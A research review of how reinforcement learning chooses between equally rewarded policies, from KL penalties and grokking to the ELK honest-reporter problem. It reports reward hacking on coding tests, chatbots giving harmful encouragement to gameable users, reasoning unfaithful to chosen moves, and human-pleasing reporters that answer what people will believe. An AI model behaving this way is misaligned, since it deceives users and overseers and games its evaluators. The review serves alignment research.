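However, training with a penalty does not always reach the best policy. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write sequences of three symbols and rewarded it whenever the first symbol matched the last, which was true of nine sequences. Each symbol the model wrote could depend only on the one before it, so the model could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single one.

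A less restricted model, which could represent the filtered model, also collapsed when β was small. The early steps towards correct answers were so large that the model converged on one answer before the penalty had much effect. Starting from a policy trained with a larger β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depended on the path training took as well as the objective. In the ModeBench experiments, stronger penalties preserved more variety but, on average, made the model less accurate.

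### Does reinforcement learning find the nearest solution?

Reinforcement learning tends to settle near the starting model, even without a KL penalty, which appears to contradict the rich-get-richer effect. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation in Theorem 5.2, which states that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence among all policies that always succeed. For a simple softmax policy, this is the filtered model, which keeps the ratio of A to B unchanged.

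The proof treats policy gradient as a repeated cycle of two operations:

- Remove the wrong answers from the current policy and scale up the rest. The result is the always-correct distribution nearest to the current policy.
- Fit the policy to that distribution.

If three behaviours have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the first operation gives them target probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the policy fits this target exactly, the ratio between the first two probabilities is still 1.5, and later cycles don't change the policy.

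A plain gradient step uses the same target but moves only part of the way. The difference between the target and the current policy is 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.5 for failure. Multiplying these by the success rate of 0.5 gives 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25, which are the logit changes calculated earlier. Because A is further below its target than B, its logit rises more, and the ratio of A's probability to B's rises above 1.5. Many more steps towards the same target would bring the ratio back to 1.5. But policy gradient recomputes the target after each step, and the new target is about 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. This target has the higher ratio, and the next step raises the ratio further.

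The detailed version of the theorem has conditions that rule this out. The possible policies must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that includes the simple softmax, and an always-correct policy must be reachable. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum over all of training. In the example with A and B, the error at each step is at least about as large as the remaining failure rate, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/(number of steps), so the errors have no finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks generally do not form an exponential family, so real training may not converge exactly to the nearest solution.

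Their experiments support a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model than training on example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some copies with GRPO or a similar method without a KL penalty, and others on example answers. At equal performance on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

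A smaller experiment had many exact ties in reward. For each image of a handwritten digit, a network had to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so five answers were correct. Training on examples taught it an arbitrary rule, such as answering 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning rewarded all five correct answers equally. The KL divergence from the starting network explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot of an earlier task, recognising pictures of clothing.

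Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct answers nearest to the starting network's probabilities and trained a network on them. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning came close to the nearest solution but did not reach it.

A policy can stay close to its starting point in KL divergence while the odds between two behaviours change a great deal. In the example with A and B, plain policy gradient has a KL divergence of 0.76 from the start when it reaches 99% success. That is only modestly above 0.64, the smallest possible divergence at that success rate, yet the odds of A to B have risen from 1.5 to 4.8. A policy that always gave some third correct answer, with a starting probability of only 0.1%, would have a divergence of 6.9. *RL's Razor* therefore gives good reason to expect the trained model to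 draw on behaviours it already had, but it does not show that their proportions stay the same.

### Other update rules

Developers can choose an update rule that treats ties differently. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses training in which the algorithm solves each step exactly, with a penalty for departing from the previous policy. The probabilities of all correct answers then grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

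Training on example answers can reverse the rich-get-richer effect. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares policy gradient with maximum likelihood, the usual objective for learning from examples, when two answers, A and B, both earn a reward of 1. Only policy gradient scales each answer's update by its current probability. With one example of each answer, maximum likelihood raises the logit of the less likely answer more, until the two are equally likely.

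Sinha and colleagues get the same result within reinforcement learning by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If B is half as likely as A, each occurrence of B receives twice the reward.

| Update rule | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Ratio of A to B after one step | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly solved step with a KL penalty | 1/β | 1/β | 1.50 | 1.50 |
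| Plain policy gradient | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.58 | Grows without limit |
| Maximum likelihood on one example of each | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Reward divided by probability | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 1 |

All four rows start from probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the last three use a step size of 1. The evaluator gives A and B the same score throughout, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the update rule.

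How an algorithm gathers its samples can matter just as much. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training on answers from a modified version of the policy, which is useful when the original rarely succeeds. In one example, the original policy gives one correct answer 1% of the time and another 4% of the time, while the modified version gives them 10% and 2% of the time. This multiplies the push towards the first answer by ten and halves the push towards the second, so training now favours the answer that used to be rarer, although both earn the same reward.

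In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed that even the best policy under this method need not preserve the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers. It favours the one that more closely resembles the answers shown to the copy, which are usually the common ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The self-distilled models relied on the easy routes and failed completely on a test that required less common ones.

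Some methods that preserve variety work well. On the hypothesis-finding benchmark HypoSpace, Sinha and colleagues' method recovered between 44% and 90% of the valid solutions, depending on the task, compared with 10% to 32% for GRPO. d'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. For their smallest model, the chance that two correct answers were different rose from 0.4% to about 38%, and the model also solved more problems.

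These two methods depend on identifying which solution the model used. A program can easily tell one graph colouring from another, but an honest reporter and a human-pleasing one may give the same answer to every training question. Both methods would then count their answers as one solution and do nothing to keep the honest reporter from disappearing.

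## How much do earlier training and the framing of the task decide?

In the toy models, the odds between two equally rewarded behaviours depend on how common each one is when reinforcement learning begins. In a real model, pretraining and fine-tuning set those odds, and the wording of a prompt can shift them for a particular task. Several research groups have tested how much this matters by keeping the evaluator fixed and changing something else.

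### Models with known training data

Researchers who study reinforcement learning usually start from a model that a company pretrained on undisclosed data, so they can't trace its behaviour to particular training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by pretraining their own small models on mathematical text, including up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are short Python programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 use code in a different layout, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose.

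The team then applied reinforcement learning on school-level word problems. A correct final answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of format. A model with 150 million parameters that had been trained on all three formats soon answered only in TinyGSM's format. When the team raised the KL coefficient tenfold, the model still gave some answers in prose, and its final accuracy was about the same.

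The formats did not score exactly the same, because a model may make fewer mistakes in one than in another. In most runs the format that was most accurate at the start won, but there were exceptions.

| Model and worked problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Most accurate at the start | Format that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and 4 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
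| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and 8 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters, all three sets | Prose least common | TinyGSM | Prose |

The models in the first two rows wrote similar mixtures of answers before reinforcement learning but ended up with opposite formats, so the starting mixture alone does not explain the difference. The second model also finished with lower accuracy than the first, so training probably failed to select a format that would have scored better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model in the third row may have settled on prose because it had the capacity to reason correctly in it.

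One detail of the study is much closer to an exact tie. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions at the top of its programs, but it settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. Python accepts both, so the choice cannot change a program's answer. This fits the rich-get-richer effect, although the preferred marks might also have spread because they occurred alongside another habit that did raise accuracy.

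Pretraining data affects both a model's style and how much it learns from reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *RL Excursions during Pre-training* that choosing suitable pretraining data mattered more on harder problems than using a larger model.

### Similar chess, different reasoning

The format of a maths solution rarely matters. It matters more whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer, which an evaluator cannot determine by checking only the answer.

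In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) taught chess to Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained some copies of the model mostly on "Best Move" examples and others mostly on "Best Line" examples, adding a little other chess data to both. Best Move examples show a position and immediately give the strongest move. Best Line examples give four to six moves of best play, counting each side's moves separately, and end with how much the position should improve.

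All copies then went through reinforcement learning on the same four tasks, such as picking the best of five candidate moves, with a reward that depended on the answer. The two kinds of example led to comparable play but to different levels of consistency between reasoning and answer, as judged by another language model. Models trained on Best Line data largely kept their reasoning consistent with their moves. The Best Move model lost this consistency during reinforcement learning and often wrote an analysis that had little to do with the move it then chose, even though its moves kept improving.

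Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model trained on Best Line examples learned how positions develop and could then put this into words. The model trained on Best Move examples may have gained strong chess intuition but little ability to explain it, so it wrote a justification for a move it had in effect already chosen. If so, the Best Line model's reasoning would help a reader learn why it prefers a move, while the Best Move model's reasoning would be made up.

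Reinforcement learning also reduced false statements about the board in the reasoning, although the reward did not depend on them. One unscored property can therefore improve during training while another gets worse, as happened in this study.

The two kinds of model had close but not equal scores. Best Move training was less stable, and Best Line models did better on tasks not used in the reinforcement learning, so a broader evaluator could have scored them differently. The team also used only one base model.

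### A tie built on purpose

Barzdukas and colleagues, who built the Alice and Bob model, ran another experiment in which two policies do earn the same reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they put a year from 2024 to 2027 at the top of each multiple-choice question and fine-tuned a small model on transcripts from three policies. The first policy, which supplied 80% of the transcripts, answers questions labelled 2024 and refuses later ones. The second (15%) answers questions labelled up to 2025, and the third (5%) answers those labelled up to 2026.

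The first round of reinforcement learning used only questions labelled 2025. The 2024 policy refuses these and gets no reward, while the other two answer them and tie. After this round, the 2025 policy had a probability of 81%. The 2026 policy had at most the remaining 19%, so the odds favoured the 2025 policy by at least 4.3 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the transcripts. The policy that was more common in the transcripts therefore stayed ahead, and its lead appears to have grown. The resulting model did well on 2025 questions and mostly refused those labelled 2026, although they were no harder.

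The tie may not have been perfect. Only about 340 of the 6,753 transcripts came from the 2026 policy, so the model may have learned to answer slightly less accurately in that role.

A second round, on questions labelled 2026, reversed the outcome. Only the 2026 policy could now earn a reward, and its probability rose to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three policies answers them.

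### Safety training before reinforcement learning

Developers usually train chat models to avoid harmful answers, and this can decide which answers a model learns to give when later training rewards harmful and harmless ones alike. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave advice to simulated users, and its reward was an AI judge's prediction of how satisfied the user would be.

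Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement would please them. One, for instance, hoped to work as a fashion model and wanted approval to start smoking to stay thin. But a chatbot could also please these users harmlessly, such as by asking them about themselves, and some of the highest-rewarded answers were safe. The researchers measured how much more each chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in gameable users than in the others.

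When the chatbot played a life coach, larger models exploited gameable users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited users less than every smaller one. To test whether size itself was the cause, the researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had been through pretraining but not chat or safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

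Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training provides a buffer. GRPO can reinforce only answers the model produces, and safety training makes harmful answers rare. But the comparison can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of chat training, since the base models lacked both. The tie was also inexact, because harmful answers probably received slightly higher rewards. Within each family of models, the one with the highest reward also gave the most harmful advice in its best-rewarded answers.

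The strength of the buffer was not visible before training. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started with no measurable exploitation. Exploitation changed relatively little in the two larger models, but it rose sharply in the 4-billion-parameter model in the second half of training, until it exceeded that of two even smaller models. As with the mathematical formats, models that looked alike at the start responded differently to the same kind of reward.

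Differences between model families can have a similar effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, cites a study in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a flawed reward even after the researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a coin toss decides every reward, all policies have the same average score. A policy that solves every problem averages 0.5, the same as one that solves none. Any consistent improvement must then come from something other than the evaluator's judgement.

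*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, made this an active research question. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

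This is puzzling because plain policy gradient should push a given answer down as often as up when the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues proposed that the imbalance comes from clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that stops an update from changing an output's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a choice with a probability of 5% gets no further upward push once it reaches 6%. A choice at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely choices more than likely ones, and could strengthen a useful habit that the model already has. In Qwen, that habit was reasoning in the style of computer code.

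Other researchers doubt this explanation and have calculated that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the main effect of clipped training under random rewards as a change in the entropy of the model's choices.

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If the MATH-500 problems were in the training data, random rewards mostly helped the model recall memorised answers.

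A third explanation is the model's accuracy. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for the coin toss to reward, so random rewards harm it less.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that neither memorised tests nor accuracy can fully explain. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of the model OLMo-2 7B. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). The later version had trained on 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1%, from a more carefully chosen mixture. The team collected answers from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers with the same rewards. They did this 16 times for each combination.

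| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, the coin toss rewarded the same number of wrong answers, so the difference comes from the model that learned from them. The later version gained more from both sets of answers, even the set its weaker predecessor wrote.

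The average across runs is a fairer measure of what random rewards do than the best run. Finding the run that reached 80% requires a test with correct answers, which is itself an informative evaluator. The gap between the average and the best run also shows how much depended on chance.

Mao and colleagues found a similar gap with correct rewards. Two versions of OLMo both started at 3.5% accuracy, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The result of training therefore depends on more about the starting model than its accuracy.

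### The same outputs under different instructions

The prompt can matter even when it contains no problem to solve. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced arithmetic questions with meaningless strings of tokens and again gave random rewards. Some prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, while others consisted entirely of random tokens. Before training, the model's accuracy on real problems was 20.5%. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. The instruction presumably led the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning, which the random updates could then strengthen by chance.

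The role that a prompt assigns can also change which models learn to cause harm. When Eshuijs and colleagues presented the chatbot as a general assistant rather than a life coach, the effect of size reversed, and larger models exploited gameable users more (a correlation of 0.81). Presenting it as a therapist alone removed this positive correlation. To get close to the life-coach results, the researchers also had to describe the user's vulnerability openly and remove hints from the user's writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing that a user wants approval. The researchers also described the chatbot as a therapist to the judge, which may have changed the rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of framing.

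Inoculation prompting uses framing deliberately. When developers expect some training answers to show an unwanted behaviour, they add an instruction asking for it during training, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they added a statement to the training prompts that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the statement was removed.

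This technique works by adding a policy to the equal-score class. Suppose a model is trained on answers that cheat on coding tests. With ordinary prompts, those answers fit a policy of always cheating but not a policy of cheating only on request. If every prompt asks for cheating, both policies fit equally well and differ only on prompts without the request, which makes this an unseen-input tie. Developers hope that a model already trained to follow instructions will learn to cheat only on request, but the scores don't favour that policy over the other.

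Later results are less encouraging than the Spanish example. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods against reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring), found that inoculation prompting gave modest protection, but with some loss of performance and results that varied widely between runs. Penalizing hacks flagged by a monitor worked better than using the same monitor to screen them out, but when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties did more damage to the model's coding.

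Training on acceptable answers can still make a model exploit tests more often if those answers were written under an instruction that encouraged it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues gave a model coding tasks with such an instruction. They removed every answer that exploited the tests, then trained the model on the rest without the instruction. The trained model exploited the tests more often than before. A plausible reason is that the remaining answers still showed traces of the instruction, such as a focus on the tests, and the model learned to reason that way by default. An evaluator that checked only for exploits would have given these answers the same grade as exploit-free answers written under a neutral prompt.

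Such framing matters partly because a model that learns to cheat on code might also misbehave elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to hack through reinforcement learning without becoming broadly misaligned. A similar experiment by the UK AI Security Institute did find some misalignment, but the rate varied widely between runs and was only about 4% to 12% in the most affected ones. Learning to hack a reward therefore does not seem to determine how a model will behave in other situations.

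Training examples that teach a model why to behave well may generalise better than examples of the behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several training sets on older Claude models and measured misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Teaching the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Comparing the training sets on that test alone could therefore have missed the difference in how well they generalised.

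### When training overrides the start

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select from what a model already does, though the experiments above might suggest otherwise. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

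On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, and it made some incorrect moves more common. Training can therefore bring out a behaviour even if its starting probability is low.

The rare moves that became common scored higher than the usual moves, which were wrong, whereas a tied behaviour has no higher score to help it. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers and only one is right. By the usual formula, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.9. If all 16 tied, each would get zero. The chess results show that a large enough difference in score can make a rare behaviour common, as when the 2026 policy rose from 5% of the transcripts to 96%. They do not show that a rare behaviour can overtake a common one that scores the same.

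Earlier training still affected how well the chess models performed. Shen and colleagues could use a pretrained model's skill at predicting human moves to predict its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. But as total compute grew, the best results came from using a larger share of it for reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

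*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), an older study, trained two general language models on chess puzzles without that preparation, and their accuracy soon stopped improving. Fine-tuning them first on 1,000 examples of reasoning by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, did not raise the accuracy they could reach and made one of them worse. The study suggests that the models lacked knowledge of chess, which Shen's models had acquired from human games.

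Attempts to influence a model's values before reinforcement learning pose a more direct challenge. Tice and colleagues trained models on text about AI systems that behave well or badly (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). The models tended to behave like the AIs in that text, and later training weakened this effect without removing it. Models trained on text about bad behaviour chose the aligned option in about 60% of test questions, compared with about 75% for those trained on text about good behaviour.

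OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same texts on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on as many about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

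On questions similar to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In more varied conversations, the first two copies behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did better than the one that had read about aligned ones. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The amount of reinforcement learning made more difference than the documents did.

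This is hard to reconcile with a simple rich-get-richer account, in which training only preserves or enlarges the differences it starts with. The copies performed about equally well on tests of science and programming, so the reward probably did not favour any of them much, and on that account the aligned and misaligned copies should have stayed apart. One possible explanation is that the documents taught the models how AIs behave in particular stories and had little effect on their conduct elsewhere. OpenAI also suggests that reading about misbehaviour may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories ended, and notes that more documents or a different kind might have had a lasting effect. Geodesic Research, which grew out of the work on alignment pretraining, now accepts that the method is not enough for every kind of later training.

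Geodesic has proposed a cleaner test. Researchers would fine-tune copies of a model to have a harmless habit that does not affect the reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning. Each copy would show the habit at a different rate before reinforcement learning, and the researchers would measure the rate again afterward.

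## Does gradient descent favour the simpler policy, and is that the honest one?

Developers add the SmartVault's reporter to a finished predictor, so the reporter has no earlier honest behaviour for training to strengthen. People often expect gradient descent to break a tie like the one between the honest and human-pleasing reporters by finding the simpler one. This would help only if the honest reporter is simpler, which depends on what "simpler" means.

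### Four meanings of "simpler"

One policy can be simpler than another by one measure and more complicated by a different one. Suppose a program has to name the weekday of any date from 2000 to 2099. It could apply a formula or look up the date in a table with 36,525 entries. The formula has the shorter description, but the table may need less computation for each answer.

"Simple" has two more senses for neural networks. One is the size of the weights, usually measured by adding up their squares. The other is the size of the region of parameter space that produces the policy. If one policy results whenever a certain weight is between 0 and 1, and another only when it is between 1 and 1.01, the first has a region 100 times as large. A random search would find the first policy 100 times as often, although gradient descent is not a random search.

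*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proved a link between short descriptions and small weights. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision, the smallest weights that can compute a very complex function have a total size of about K / log₂ K, in suitable units. This is about 50,000 when K is one million and about 96,000 when K is two million, so a function with a higher K needs larger weights. However, gradient descent may not find the smallest weights.

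### How a cost breaks a tie

Developers can build a preference for simplicity into training by minimising

total = score loss + λ × cost

The score loss measures how far the policy falls short on the evaluator's score, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts towards the total. If two policies have the same score loss, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total, however small λ is. When the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is called weight decay.

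*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a very small example. A model multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly.

| w₁ | w₂ | Answer to 1 + 1 | Sum of squared weights | Answer to 3 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

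Musat started the model at w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. Because both inputs are 1, the training error pushed both weights up equally, and after about ten steps the model was close to (0, 2). Without weight decay it would have stayed there, so the starting point would have determined which solution it learned. With weight decay, it moved slowly along the line of perfect solutions and after a few hundred steps reached roughly (1, 1), where it could add any two numbers. Musat proved that larger networks behave similarly in the limit of tiny steps and very weak weight decay. Once such a network fits its examples, it moves in whichever direction shrinks the weights fastest while preserving the fit.

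Weight decay led the model to addition here because addition has the smallest weights. But the training example also fits the rule "double the second number", the solution at (0, 2). If people had wanted that rule, weight decay would have moved the model away from it to addition.

The size of λ matters when the scores differ. In the glass-diamond example, the honest reporter disagreed with 3% of the human labels and the human-pleasing one with 2%. If the score loss is the share of labels missed, the honest reporter has the lower total loss only if its penalty, before it is multiplied by λ, is lower by more than 0.01/λ. That threshold is 0.1 at λ = 0.1 and 10 at λ = 0.001.

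### Two circuits that fit the same data

Grokking is the best-studied case of weight decay favouring one of two solutions in a real network. The network first learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it quite suddenly gets the new ones right too. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues studied this mainly in small networks learning addition modulo 113, where counting returns to zero after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7.

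Their explanation involves two circuits, or parts of the network that carry out a computation. One memorises the training answers and the other uses a general method. Both answer the training questions correctly, but the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which takes larger weights. A circuit is "efficient" if it reaches a given confidence with small weights. When the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty on large weights by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. The network memorises first because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

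The memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, but the general circuit does not. Suppose the memorising circuit incurs a penalty of 0.04 units per example and the general circuit incurs a fixed penalty of 60 units. The general circuit then has the lower penalty once the training set exceeds 1,500 examples. Changing λ multiplies both penalties equally, so the threshold stays the same.

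Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on every possible sum and then continuing the training on only a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, the networks' accuracy on the sums left out fell from perfect to almost zero, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". As predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. They also trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, slightly above the estimated threshold. At least six ended up with partial accuracy on new sums, as if the two circuits were still about equally strong.

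Later researchers have disputed how general this explanation is. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without any weight decay, in networks whose weights kept growing. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that shrinking weights are neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. But *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found results consistent with weight decay being a main driver. Varma and colleagues already knew of grokking without weight decay and suggested that gradient descent has other biases with a similar effect. Grokking in networks with growing weights shows that a penalty on weights can't be the whole explanation. The growth does not by itself show that the general circuit is inefficient, because a network without weight decay can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, which makes its weights grow.

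The update rule also affects what a network learns. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different update rules. All the networks fitted the training examples, but some never learned to handle new sums. The others used the same general method but spread it over very different numbers of neurons. The first layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons with Adam, a standard optimiser, and 254 when the researchers rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron.

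The two kinds of network had nearly the same training loss and total weight size, so they would be about equally simple by a measure based on weights. But the networks with fewer active neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the others were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

Grokking gives little reason to expect weight decay to favour honesty. In grokking, weight decay favours a general method over memorising because memorising requires larger weights with every new example. The human-pleasing reporter also uses a general method, so its weights need not grow as labels are added.

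### Is honesty cheaper?

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be lower for the honest reporter. They tried five and found a counterexample to each.

Penalising complexity, for example with weight decay, favours the honest reporter when the predictor is small. The human-pleasing reporter has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. The honest reporter needs only a translation for each human concept, and very few translations if it has to answer just one question. But the translation can get longer as the predictor grows more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

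Their illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or drift diagonally. To report a drifting object, the honest reporter must know exactly which arrangement of cells makes one up. If an object consists of ten million cells, the description of that arrangement is very long. The human-pleasing reporter only needs to know that such objects drift.

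A predictor that is good at forecasting human behaviour already contains a model of people. A reporter trained together with the predictor could probably reuse that model, which would make the human-pleasing reporter even simpler. Christiano and colleagues consider this reuse a secondary problem, because the human-pleasing reporter can be simpler than the honest one even if it has to model people by itself.

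Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computation time was more promising. The predictor has already inferred where the diamond is, so the honest reporter can reuse that work, while the human-pleasing one has to reason from the video again. But reading the answer could still be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables, and human reasoning about easy training cases may be quick to imitate. Developers would therefore need training questions that are hard to work out from the video but easy for a reporter that reads the predictor. An encrypted message would not help, because both reporters might fail to decode it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly designed training set would make honesty take less computation, and left this for further research.

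The third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. Developers could penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a false screen that tears much later. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human-pleasing reporter can't predict that viewers will notice until the predictor has also computed the tear.

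A bad reporter can avoid the wait by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Suppose a skilled thief hacks the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is hacked, people will certainly think the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether the thief will steal it. The bad reporter immediately answers "yes", before an honest one could know the answer.

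Such a reporter would probably contain something close to an honest translation, combined with shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could learn the parts separately, through imitative generalization, then keep only the translation. They thought there was less than a 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this. Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed letting the reporter read only a few fixed variables. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store facts in a list, in the order it encountered them, so no fixed place would hold the diamond's location.

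A fourth idea was to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest reporter translates the internal variables of one particular predictor. It might locate the diamond by comparing the 38th variable with the 187th, and its answers would be meaningless if another predictor used those variables for something else. The human-pleasing reporter uses only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

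A bad reporter can get around this penalty by carrying a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. The description is short if the predictor is simple, as with the three rules of the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues still saw significant promise in the penalty when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they thought was the typical case. Two contest entries extended it to reporters that could easily be adapted to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a reporter so scrambled that nobody could adapt it.

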